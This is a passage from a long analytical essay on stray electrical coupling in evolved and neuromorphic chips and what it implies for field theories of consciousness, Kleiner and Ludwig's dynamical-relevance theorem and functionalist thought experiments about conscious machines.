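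To narrow this down, an experimenter could clamp the bottom-right cell and make another unconnected cell switch in the same pattern. If a distant cell on the same supply line restored the performance, the supply would be the likely route. If only an adjacent cell did so, a more local route would be more likely, though local supply wiring could still be responsible.

### Temperature, position and later attempts

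At its usual temperature of about 31 °C, the finished circuit could tell the two tones apart with a wide margin. Thompson found that the output stayed at 5 volts for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kilohertz. When a light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the faster tone began to drop out briefly. When cool evening air brought the chip down to 23.5 °C, similar errors appeared for the slower tone. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved.

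Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the old region, its best circuit again did worse, but another one worked perfectly.

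The circuit therefore relied on physical details that vary from place to place and with temperature. The delays of ordinary wired connections vary too, so a circuit without any stray coupling could have failed the same tests. The failures therefore don't show that this circuit relied on stray coupling.

Repeating the work became difficult when the manufacturer discontinued the chip and the industry began to encrypt configuration file formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose format other engineers had decoded. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved a slower oscillator, like one that Thompson had made in 1995. It produced no output on two of three other chips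 and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the chip on which it had evolved to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the oscillator worked normally again when the chip cooled.

These results confirm that evolved circuits can depend on a particular piece of silicon. They do not explain Thompson's unconnected cells, because Whitley and colleagues report no clamping test and were still working on repeating the tone experiment.

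### How McFadden uses the experiment

McFadden suggested in 2020 that the Sussex group may have accidentally built a computer sensitive to electromagnetic fields. In his account, the chip worked best at night because it had evolved mostly at night, while the researchers listened to the radio. He says they concluded that the chip had evolved to use its coupling with the radio.

None of this is in Thompson's paper, and the timing does not fit. Testing fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations, at five seconds per test, would take 14.5 days nonstop. Thompson reports that the experiment took two to three weeks, so it must have run during the day as well. McFadden also cites a 1997 *New Scientist* article, which may be the source of the story. Whitley and colleagues list closeness to FM radio stations among the conditions that early evolved circuits came to depend on, but they do not connect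 it with the tone discriminator.

McFadden's 2025 paper, *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, leaves out the radio and says the team concluded that evolution had "likely harnessed" electromagnetic coupling between components of the chip. This is closer to the original but still too strong, because Thompson called such coupling only a possible mechanism.

In 2020 McFadden also described the result as an algorithm in space rather than time, which is an odd description of a circuit whose whole task was to compare durations. If field coupling did occur, the circuit would meet his theory's requirement that a field influence what the components do. But the field would not necessarily have carried complex information, since the circuit only had to separate two tones.

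### Training with a chip's defects

Evolution on a real chip can exploit any effect that changes the score, even one that nobody has identified, whereas training in software can use only the effects that engineers put into their model. Two recent studies of neural-network hardware include defects in their software models, but treat them in different ways.

Sakemi and colleagues modelled a synapse whose current depends on the membrane voltage of the neuron it feeds. An ideal synapse would deliver the same current whatever that voltage was. In their model, a positive weight w instead contributes

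w · (1 − v/E)

where v is the membrane voltage and E is a limit called the reversal potential. Both are in units of the firing threshold. If v is 0.5 and E is 3, the synapse delivers 83 per cent of its ideal current, and if E is 100, it delivers 99.5 per cent. Biological synapses also have reversal potentials, so this defect makes a silicon neuron more like a real one.

Sakemi and colleagues trained networks with different values of E. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell as the defect grew stronger, but by no more than about one percentage point. A moderate defect, with E at about 3, gave a larger network its best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Both results came from software. The circuit they designed had only five neurons in each of two layers, and they tested it in simulation on a much simpler task, sorting irises by species.

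The useful defect in this study is in how a synapse acts on its intended target, so it is not stray coupling. The researchers accounted for stray capacitance only by scaling all the synaptic currents by one factor. Their network model contains no unintended influence between neurons.

Filippeschi and colleagues did include stray coupling in their training, in the form of the floating-gate crosstalk described earlier. Their model divides each operation into short intervals and weakens a weight during those when an adjacent input line is active. During retraining, they used this model to calculate the network's outputs, but they used an ideal model without crosstalk to work out how to adjust the weights. The adjustments could therefore correct errors caused by crosstalk, but they contained no information about how to make use of it.

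Retraining brought the smallest network almost back to its original accuracy and made the two larger ones slightly more accurate than before. The larger networks' gain may have come from learning to exploit crosstalk or just from learning to cope with rounding, because they were compared with networks whose signals had been rounded to 5 bits after training, whereas retraining took both rounding and crosstalk into account. A fairer comparison would retrain a network with rounding alone. In one of the larger networks, retraining also brought the answers to individual images closer to those of the ideal network, as would be expected if the network were compensating.

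### Depending on an effect without benefiting from it

A network that compensates for crosstalk can come to need it. Suppose that a neighbouring line is nearly always active and reduces a weight by 5 per cent. To obtain an effective weight of 1, training will store about 1.053. If an engineer then adds a shield that removes the crosstalk, the weight will be 5 per cent too large and the network may make more mistakes. Crosstalk never improved this network, yet removing it does harm. (The 5 per cent comes from the earlier example and is not a measured value.)

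The same could be true of Thompson's unconnected cells. One of them may have disturbed its neighbours from an early generation, while evolution tuned the rest of the circuit to work with the disturbance. Clamping the cell would then upset the tuning, even if the circuit could have evolved just as well without the cell's influence. Thompson's clamping test therefore shows that the final circuit depended on these cells, but not that their influence was an advantage.

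A researcher could test whether stray coupling gives an advantage by running evolution many times in two versions of a detailed simulation, one with the coupling and one without. If circuits with the coupling reached a given score sooner or with fewer cells, the coupling would be useful. Such a simulation would be demanding because it would have to include effects that normal circuit models leave out.

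### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology disagree about what makes an effect a function rather than a side effect. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is whatever past selection favoured it for. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in earlier animals, so pumping is their function and making a sound is not. On the causal-role account, a part's function is what it now contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of its history.

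The table applies both accounts to the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Present causal role | Selected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ephaptic inhibition between a fly's taste neurons | Suppresses the response to bitter substances | Plausible, but not shown |
| Ephaptic effects in the mammalian cortex | Can alter spike timing; contribution to behaviour unknown | Not shown |
| Thompson's unconnected cells | Needed for telling the tones apart | Only if their influence raised the score in earlier generations |
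| Crosstalk in a retrained network | Part of how the stored weights give the right result | None; training only adapted to it |
| Ordinary crosstalk | Contributes to errors | None |

The causal-role account is easy to satisfy because what counts as a function depends on which ability one wants to explain. Crosstalk that makes a chip misclassify an image plays no role in the chip's ability to classify correctly, but it does play a role in the chip's tendency to make that mistake. Most people would not call that role a function. A causal-role theorist can restrict the account to abilities that matter to the system or its users, but then it matters again whether the coupling was intended or useful.

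The selected-effect account requires evidence about the past, which is hard to get for brains. McFadden thinks field-sensitive circuits inevitably evolve once fields affect an animal's fitness, but their evolution also requires inherited differences in sensitivity and a benefit large enough for selection to act on. In 2025 he pointed to the ion channel that controls the direction of ephaptic inhibition in flies. The human version of the channel can replace the fly's, which he takes as a sign that ephaptic communication is ancient. But the channel also maintains the voltage that the taste neurons depend on, and evolution may have preserved it for that reason.

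A researcher who saved every generation of an evolved chip would have its complete history. They could find the mutation that first made an unconnected cell active, then load the bit strings from just before and just after it onto the same silicon. A higher score with the mutation would suggest that selection favoured it, although the researcher would still have to show that stray coupling caused the improvement. Selection in such a case favours a bit string that uses the coupling, but the coupling itself is a property of the silicon and was there from the start. Similarly, the conductivity of the fluid in a brain did not evolve for the sake of ephaptic signals.

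### Whether it matters that nobody intended the coupling

Tossing a coin 1,800 times could in principle produce Thompson's final string. The coin-tossed string would give the same voltages, currents and fields as the evolved one if it were loaded onto the same region of the same chip at the same temperature. On the selected-effect account, the unconnected cells would have no function in the coin-tossed circuit because nothing selected them, but a theory that places consciousness in the physical field has to treat both circuits alike.

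The same applies to intention. Once Filippeschi and colleagues added crosstalk to their model, the engineers were planning for it, but nothing in the chip had changed.

A circuit's history could still matter under field theories that require representation, such as McFadden's, in which the field must encode real objects. Some philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it was selected to carry that information. On this view, the evolved circuit's output might represent a tone, but the identical output of the coin-tossed circuit would represent nothing. McFadden could avoid this result by defining representation in terms of present correlations, but ordinary crosstalk would then count as representation more easily, because a disturbance from a spike wire correlates reliably with the spikes.

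A circuit's history is also evidence of whether its coupling carries organised information. An accidental coupling between two wires is unlikely to, since nothing has arranged it to do so. It is more likely if selection over thousands of generations has favoured the circuit for what its coupling does, at least to the extent that the task requires organised information.

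## Does suppressing stray coupling rule a chip out?

Thompson's circuit may have used stray coupling, but engineers who design ordinary mixed-signal chips try to prevent it. If consciousness needs circuits to interact through a field, their success might seem to rule these chips out. The argument has three premises:

1. Consciousness requires the elements of a system to influence one another through a field.
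2. Chip designers suppress this kind of influence between circuits.
3. An influence that designers suppress cannot meet the requirement.

The conclusion is that a chip designed this way is not conscious. Percy and colleagues similarly exclude digital computers partly because these machines damp or shield their fields. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe a related argument by Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, whereas engineers build digital computers to suppress chaotic effects.

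### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from McFadden's theory, which requires the field to act back on the neurons, but not from Pockett's, which requires the field to affect neurons only when someone reports the experience. So even complete suppression would not rule out a chip under every field theory.

The second premise is only partly true, because a shield can weaken an influence while strengthening the field. Suppose that a digital wire at 1 volt lies half a micrometre from a membrane node at 0 volts. The field between them is about 2 million volts per metre. A thin grounded plate halfway between them doubles the field beside the wire to 4 million volts per metre, although almost none of it now reaches the membrane. Designers also leave the field inside each transistor alone, since the transistor needs it to work. (As before, figures that rest on assumed or combined values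 are calculations made here.)

Designers consider a disturbance sufficiently suppressed when the error it causes in a circuit's output is within a tolerance, whatever the strength of the field. The logic gate in the first section's example tolerates a disturbance of 0.3 volts, about 30 times the 9.6 millivolts that can make a silicon neuron fire by mistake. A digital chip can therefore meet its specification with much stronger stray coupling than an analogue chip could.

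The third premise wrongly equates suppressed coupling with absent coupling. The 45-millivolt error that Aamir and colleagues found in a hand-tuned neuron is 4.5 per cent of a 1-volt climb to threshold, yet the neuron's spike times stayed close to the ideal ones. In the brain-slice experiments, ephaptic coupling moved neurons by up to about 2 to 5 per cent of their climb to threshold. A designer who accepted errors of 4.5 per cent could therefore accept stray coupling as strong, relative to the climb, as ephaptic coupling. The comparison does not show that the chip has such coupling, since mismatch may well account for most of the 45 millivolts.

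The third premise would be better if it said that an influence must change what the system does to meet the requirement. This version fits McFadden's condition for agency, and it excludes digital chips, whose noise margins stop stray coupling from changing a bit. But on a mixed-signal chip, stray coupling can shift spikes without exceeding the tolerance. Campero and colleagues similarly argue that if consciousness requires analogue processing, strictly digital AI cannot be conscious, but neuromorphic AI still might be.

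### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) prove a theorem that resembles this argument but does not involve fields. Their only assumption is that consciousness affects how a system's states change over time, which they call dynamical relevance. They revised the paper as *The case for neurons* (2024).

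They illustrate the idea with a theory that predicts a car's path from its steering, brakes and accelerator. A heavy box in the boot changes the path, so load is dynamically relevant with respect to that theory. The colour of the seats is not. For consciousness, the comparison is with a reference theory T, such as a theory of neurons or of physics, that leaves consciousness out. Let k_T be the path through a system's possible states that T predicts, and let k_M|T be the path that a theory of consciousness M predicts, described in T's terms. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M, with respect to T, if

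the system is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|T ≠ k_T

In other words, a conscious system never evolves exactly as T alone predicts. Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness dynamically relevant without qualification only if this holds for the true theory of consciousness and at least one reference theory.

They do not claim to have proved that it does. They take the idea seriously mainly because experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports and on brain recordings. If consciousness made no difference to those reports and recordings, they could not be evidence about it.

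The theorem also depends on how manufacturers check processors. Before production, engineers use simulations and formal methods to check that the design will carry out the intended computation. After production, they test the finished chips. Kleiner and Ludwig express the two checks as equations:

k_F|comp = k_comp

k*|comp = k_comp

Here k_comp is the path the processor's specification prescribes, k_F is the path fundamental physics (in practice, quantum theory) predicts, and k* is what actually happens. The vertical bar again means "described in the terms of". Leakage currents, for example, could make the first equation fail, so designers have to control them.

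The proof is short if consciousness has to change the computation itself. The second equation rules out any such change on a verified processor, so the processor cannot be conscious. But consciousness might instead affect only something below the level of the computation, such as voltages. For this case, Kleiner and Ludwig argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the processor is conscious on some actual path.
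2. By the second equation, that path carries out the prescribed computation, so the processor is conscious when it carries out this computation.
3. By the first equation, the path that physics predicts without consciousness carries out the same computation.
4. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, so the processor must also be conscious on the path that physics predicts.
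5. Dynamical relevance implies that a conscious system never follows that path, which is a contradiction.

Kleiner and Ludwig base the fourth step on what they think people mean by asking whether an AI system is conscious. A field theorist will reject this step, because two paths can carry out the same computation with different fields, and on a field theory only one of them might be conscious. The longer proof therefore relies on an assumption that contradicts field theories. The short proof doesn't need that assumption, and it leads to the same conclusion about digital chips as the better version of the third premise.

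### Is crosstalk a random imperfection?

Kleiner and Ludwig consider the objection that verification is imperfect and may leave room for consciousness to act. They reply that consciousness should have systematic effects, whereas the imperfections that verification misses are likely to be "mostly random in nature".

This description does not fit crosstalk, which is repeatable. The same voltage change on the same wires moves the same charge each time. On the floating-gate chip, crosstalk was regular enough for Filippeschi and colleagues to improve their predictions by including it in their model. Coupling through the silicon is just as repeatable. Xu and Friedman measured it by adding up samples from many clock cycles, which works only if the disturbance recurs at the same point in each cycle.

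On a digital processor, most of this systematic disturbance stays within the noise margins and never causes a computational error. A crosstalk fault that testing missed could still occur whenever a particular pattern of data made several wires switch together. Such a fault is also systematic, but the layout and the data fully explain it, and it would occur whether or not the processor was conscious.

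A field theorist might answer that these explanations do not compete, because if consciousness is a field, an explanation in terms of that field already includes consciousness. The question is then whether an ordinary electrical effect can be dynamically relevant at all.

### Dynamical relevance and ordinary physics

Kleiner and Ludwig use a lemma (a smaller, supporting result) to extend their main result to every reference theory. The lemma states that if consciousness is dynamically relevant with respect to a higher-level theory, such as a theory of neurons, it is also dynamically relevant with respect to any theory beneath it, such as quantum theory.

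The lemma requires the higher-level theory to be exact. Let U be the upper theory and L the lower one, and suppose that the actual path is the one that L predicts. To prove the lemma, Kleiner and Ludwig need to show that the actual path is then also the one that U predicts. This follows only if

k_L|U = k_U

which means that L's prediction, described in U's terms, is exactly U's own prediction. The 2023 version of the paper does not assume this, and even notes that L's path need not be one that U allows. The lemma does not follow without it. The 2024 version adds the assumption for all reference theories.

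A chip shows what can go wrong when the upper theory is only approximate. Let U describe the circuits in the netlist, and let L also include every stray capacitance in the layout. Suppose U predicts a spike after 10 microseconds, but a 9.6-millivolt disturbance makes it occur after about 9.9. If consciousness were the field responsible, it would be dynamically relevant with respect to U, which predicts the spike too late, but not with respect to L, which predicts it correctly. The same happens in neuroscience when a model of neurons leaves out ephaptic coupling.

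The added assumption repairs the lemma but makes dynamical relevance much harder to accept. If consciousness is relevant with respect to any reference theory, it must also be relevant with respect to quantum theory, so a conscious brain must behave differently from what quantum theory predicts. Kleiner and Ludwig describe dynamical relevance as a weak assumption and suggest that several current theories imply it, including global neuronal workspace theory. That theory ties consciousness to a network of neurons with long-range connections, but this description doesn't require the neurons to depart from known physics.

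McFadden's theory does not require this either. The brain's field is an ordinary electromagnetic field, and quantum theory already covers its effect on ion channels. On his theory, consciousness is therefore dynamically relevant relative to a simplified model of neurons, but not relative to fundamental physics. Under the 2024 assumption, the simplified model no longer counts as a reference theory, so consciousness is not dynamically relevant on his theory and the theorem does not apply to it.

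Kleiner and Ludwig accept something similar for theories that tie consciousness to particular physical states. They explain that such a theory is compatible with either dynamical relevance or its denial, because how a physical state relates to an experience is a separate question from how the state changes over time.

This also weakens their argument from experiments. If consciousness is information in the brain's field, a person's report can depend on consciousness by depending on the field. That would require no departure from known physics, and experiments on consciousness would still make sense.

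No published paper appears to reply to the theorem directly, though Kleiner and Ludwig discuss several objections themselves.

### Verification and calibration on BrainScaleS-2

The theorem applies only to processors that engineers have verified, so how it applies to a mixed-signal chip depends on what verification means for that chip. In *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues used different methods to verify the digital and analogue parts of BrainScaleS-2.

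The digital part comes close to the kind of verification Kleiner and Ludwig describe. Engineers could run the same test program on a simulation of the design and on the manufactured chip, then compare the results. The simulation included the external control circuits that communicate with the chip and used simplified models of blocks such as the memory.

The analogue neurons have no program to execute exactly. They are meant to follow a mathematical model:

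C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + g · Δ · exp[(V − V_T)/Δ] − w + I

The leak and the input current I are the same as in the neuron in the first section, with E as the resting voltage. The exponential term makes the voltage rise sharply above a soft threshold V_T, and Δ sets how sharply. The variable w slows the neuron down after it fires.

Grübl and colleagues correct for mismatch by calibrating each neuron to a target operating point. They practised this before manufacture, using software that added random variations to a simulated circuit to create a set of virtual neurons, then adjusted each neuron's settings until it behaved as intended. One method is a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the right setting. They say verifying such complex circuits is a challenge because errors spread through a circuit and its parameters affect one another.

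Calibration of this kind does not establish the exact equality that the theorem needs. At best, it shows that

|t_chip − t_model| ≤ ε

where t_chip and t_model are the actual and intended times of a spike and ε is the tolerance. Any smaller deviation passes, whether it is random or systematic.

Calibration is also poorly suited to removing stray coupling between neurons, because crosstalk from a neighbour's spikes varies with the neighbour's activity. If engineers calibrate a neuron while its neighbours are silent, the error appears when the neighbours start to fire. If the neighbours are active during calibration, the settings may absorb their average effect and be wrong when they fall silent. A single correction does work for mismatch, which is fixed, and for crosstalk in the chip's parameter memory, as long as the stored settings it depends on do not change.

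Even a silicon neuron that follows this equation perfectly will sometimes amplify small disturbances, which a digital gate that meets its specification would remove. Below V_T, the leak makes a small change in voltage fade, but above V_T the exponential term outweighs the leak and the change grows.

Engineers could instead specify probabilities, for example by allowing each neuron's spikes to vary randomly by up to 50 nanoseconds. Kleiner and Ludwig note that consciousness could then affect which permitted values occur, but not their probabilities. They doubt that this leaves enough room for systematic effects. Testing each neuron separately would leave more room than they suggest, because crosstalk could make two neighbours fire early or late together while each neuron's own variation stayed within its specification. Engineers would have to test the neurons' joint behaviour to detect this.

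The theorem might therefore exclude the digital processors on BrainScaleS-2 without excluding the neurons beside them.

### Computation that depends on its hardware

In a later paper, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) similarly separates programmable computers from other systems, but without assuming dynamical relevance. The paper starts from a distinction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who calls a program "immortal" because it can run on any suitable machine, and a computation "mortal" if a system has learned it by using the unknown peculiarities of one piece of hardware, so that its parameters are useless on any other.

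Kleiner assumes that computational functionalism is true, which means that some computation is necessary for each kind of experience. A system can run a program only if it can carry out the program's basic instructions. Some conscious animals presumably cannot carry out the instruction set of any computer, so the computation that makes them conscious cannot be a program. It cannot be a Turing computation (the kind that conventional computers perform) either, because a programmer can write a program for any Turing computation. Kleiner concludes that it must be a mortal computation.

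The claim about instructions is one weakness. A circuit that can only sort lists cannot run a computer's instruction set, but it seems natural to say it carries out the same sorting method as a program. An animal might likewise carry out one particular computation without being programmable.

Kleiner also allows a "mortal" computation to be either a Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows or one that goes beyond Turing computation. But only the second reading is consistent with his premises, which imply that every Turing computation is a program and that every program is immortal.

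Thompson's tone discriminator looks mortal, because it performed worse when he loaded it into another part of the chip. But a circuit that works on only one piece of silicon may still compute nothing that a Turing machine couldn't. If engineers could measure all the relevant peculiarities of the silicon, a program might reproduce what the circuit does. Filippeschi and colleagues did something like this when they modelled crosstalk in software. A network can also learn to depend on ordinary mismatch, so mortality does not require stray coupling.

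Shielding and calibration help the same network behave the same way on different chips, which brings a chip closer to immortal computation. If Kleiner is right, this may count against consciousness in a mixed-signal chip even if no field theory is true. But he does not consider the question settled, because an immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one.

Philosophers call a process medium independent if it can occur in any material with the right structure. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) asks whether this is feasible in practice. Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description explains its observed behaviour and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material.

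Chirimuuta argues that the brain fails this test. Processes that exploit the properties of their material save energy, so evolution would not have given the brain the independence from its material that digital computers have. On a chip, such independence takes extra space or power, because grounded metal, wider gaps and larger currents are needed to suppress stray coupling and keep the neurons close to their netlist. This supports the idea that an evolved brain would not suppress every field effect. But Chirimuuta's argument concerns efficiency and performance, and it doesn't establish that consciousness depends on the material.

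### Two chips with the same spikes

The two chips from the first section produce the same spikes, although only one has shields between its neurons. If they share a netlist, this could happen in two ways.

In the first case, the stray coupling on the unshielded chip is too weak to change any spike. In the second case, it is strong enough to change spikes, but calibration compensates for it. For example, the voltage on neuron A's spike wire might rise just before neuron B reaches its threshold and stay high until B has fired, which raises B's membrane voltage by 9.6 millivolts. If engineers raise B's threshold by the same amount, B fires at the same time as on the shielded chip.

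A functionalist who cares only about the pattern of spikes will treat the chips alike in both cases. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) defend the more demanding view that a computation relevant to consciousness must not depend on how an observer labels its states. Campero and colleagues give the example of a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. It is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1, but an OR gate if 5 volts means 0.

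Ma and Kanai therefore look at how a system responds when someone changes one of its variables. Suppose an experimenter silences neuron A, which has no synapse onto B, and B's membrane voltage climbs by 1 volt in 10 microseconds. In the second case, B will fire about 96 nanoseconds later on the unshielded chip, because the extra voltage that offset its raised threshold is gone. On the shielded chip, B will fire at the same time as before. The chips have produced the same spikes with different causal organisation, so a functionalist of this kind could give different verdicts on them.

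In the first case, silencing A changes B's voltage slightly but doesn't affect its spikes. Whether this counts depends on how finely the functionalist describes the chip. Ma and Kanai want to choose the level of description based on the system's own dynamics, for instance by finding the level at which interventions are most informative about what happens next. A change well below the thermal noise would probably not matter at that level.

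McFadden's theory also distinguishes the two cases. If the coupling never changes a spike, neither chip's stray field has agency. If calibration compensates for the coupling, a stray field helps determine when B fires on the unshielded chip but not on the shielded one. The unshielded chip would then have a small amount of agency that the shielded chip lacks, although its field may still be too simple for awareness. Under Pockett's theory, only the shape of the field matters, and neither chip's field is likely to have the right shape.

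If only one chip were conscious, its output could not reveal this, because both would give identical reports. Kleiner and Erik Hoel have used a similar situation to challenge theories of consciousness in general. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) summarises their argument and replies to it. In their argument, an experimenter tests a theory by comparing its predictions with what the system's reports imply. If one system can replace another without changing the reports, but the theory makes different predictions for the two, at least one prediction must conflict with the reports. The argument assumes that the reports are valid. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes the result as a dilemma in which theories are either falsified by substitution or trivial.

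A field theorist can reject the assumption and say that the shielded chip's reports are not evidence of experience. That reply is reasonable if engineers designed the machine to produce certain outputs, but the theory then needs other evidence, such as experiments that change the field in human volunteers.

Functionalists who think consciousness depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances face a different problem. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited (2016)* describes a thought experiment by Tim Maudlin about two machines, Klara and Olympia. Klara performs a computation that is supposed to be conscious, and Olympia replays a recording of Klara's states. Copies of Klara can be connected to Olympia so that they take over if anything departs from the recording, but nothing does. If these functionalists are right, connecting the copies would make Olympia conscious even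 though the copies stay inactive.

The shields raise a milder form of this problem. Suppose that A never falls silent during the run. The chips then differ in how B would have responded if A had fallen silent, and a functionalist may treat this difference as important even though it never affects a spike. A field theorist has an easier answer, because the shields change the actual field throughout the run.

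Replaying the spikes separates the two views further. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every spike in a person's brain during a conscious experience and playing the spikes back into the same neurons. If external signals controlled each neuron on a chip and reproduced every voltage as well as every spike, the fields would be the same as in the original run. A theory that considers only the field would therefore have to treat the two runs alike. A functionalist could say that the replay lacks the causal organisation of the original, because changing one neuron would no longer affect the others.

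Similar questions arise when philosophers imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with functionally equivalent artificial ones. Parra (2025) argues in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* that this idea does not withstand scrutiny. Ephaptic coupling creates at least one difficulty, because a shielded replacement that fired at the right times would not affect its neighbours through its field as the original did. It would be functionally equivalent only if that influence did not matter or the replacement reproduced it in another way.

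### A simulation that includes every stray coupling

The last thought experiment keeps all the coupling but removes the chip. A digital computer simulates an unshielded mixed-signal chip, including every stray capacitance. For each node j, it solves

Σ_i C_ji · d(V_j − V_i)/dt = I_j

where C_ji is the capacitance between nodes j and i, one of the nodes is ground, and I_j is the current that flows into node j through the transistors. BrainScaleS-2 has 130,816 possible pairs of membrane nodes alone, although most pairs are too far apart to have any noticeable capacitance. Similar equations could describe the silicon and the supply lines.

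Someone who thinks consciousness requires analogue processing might object that a digital computer can only approximate continuous voltages. Campero and colleagues cite a mathematical result that analogue computers can solve some differential equations no discrete system can. But thermal noise limits how much precision a real chip can use. With 42 microvolts of noise, a 1-volt range contains about 24,000 steps the size of the noise, which a 15-bit number can represent. A digital simulation would not reproduce the exact noise from a particular run of the chip, but neither would running the chip again.

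A functionalist will usually say that the simulation is conscious if the chip is, because the simulated neurons affect each other as the chip's neurons do. If false spikes from crosstalk are part of the relevant organisation, the simulation includes them. Ma and Kanai are more cautious. They accept that a simulation can reproduce how a system would respond to interventions, but they do not think this settles whether the simulation has the system's causal powers.

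The simulation also runs at a different speed. Campero and colleagues discuss Shiller's question about a computer paused for a thousand years in the middle of an experience. A functionalist has to decide whether the experience lasts the whole thousand years or stops during the pause. The question arises less easily for an analogue chip, because its membrane voltages keep leaking when no new input arrives.

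Others besides field theorists could reject the simulation while accepting the chip. Under integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on the causal structure of a system's physical parts, even a simulated brain on a conventional computer would not be conscious, as *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* notes. Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem also applies, because the simulation runs on a verified processor and every simulated crosstalk error is a correct step in the program. If consciousness has to change the computation, adding more stray coupling to the program will not make the simulation conscious.

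To a field theorist, the simulated field is only a set of numbers. The computer running the simulation has real fields around its memory and logic circuits, but their form depends on how it stores and processes those numbers, so two computers could run the same simulation with quite different fields. A field theorist therefore has to examine each computer's own field, however accurately the simulation reproduces the chip's stray coupling.
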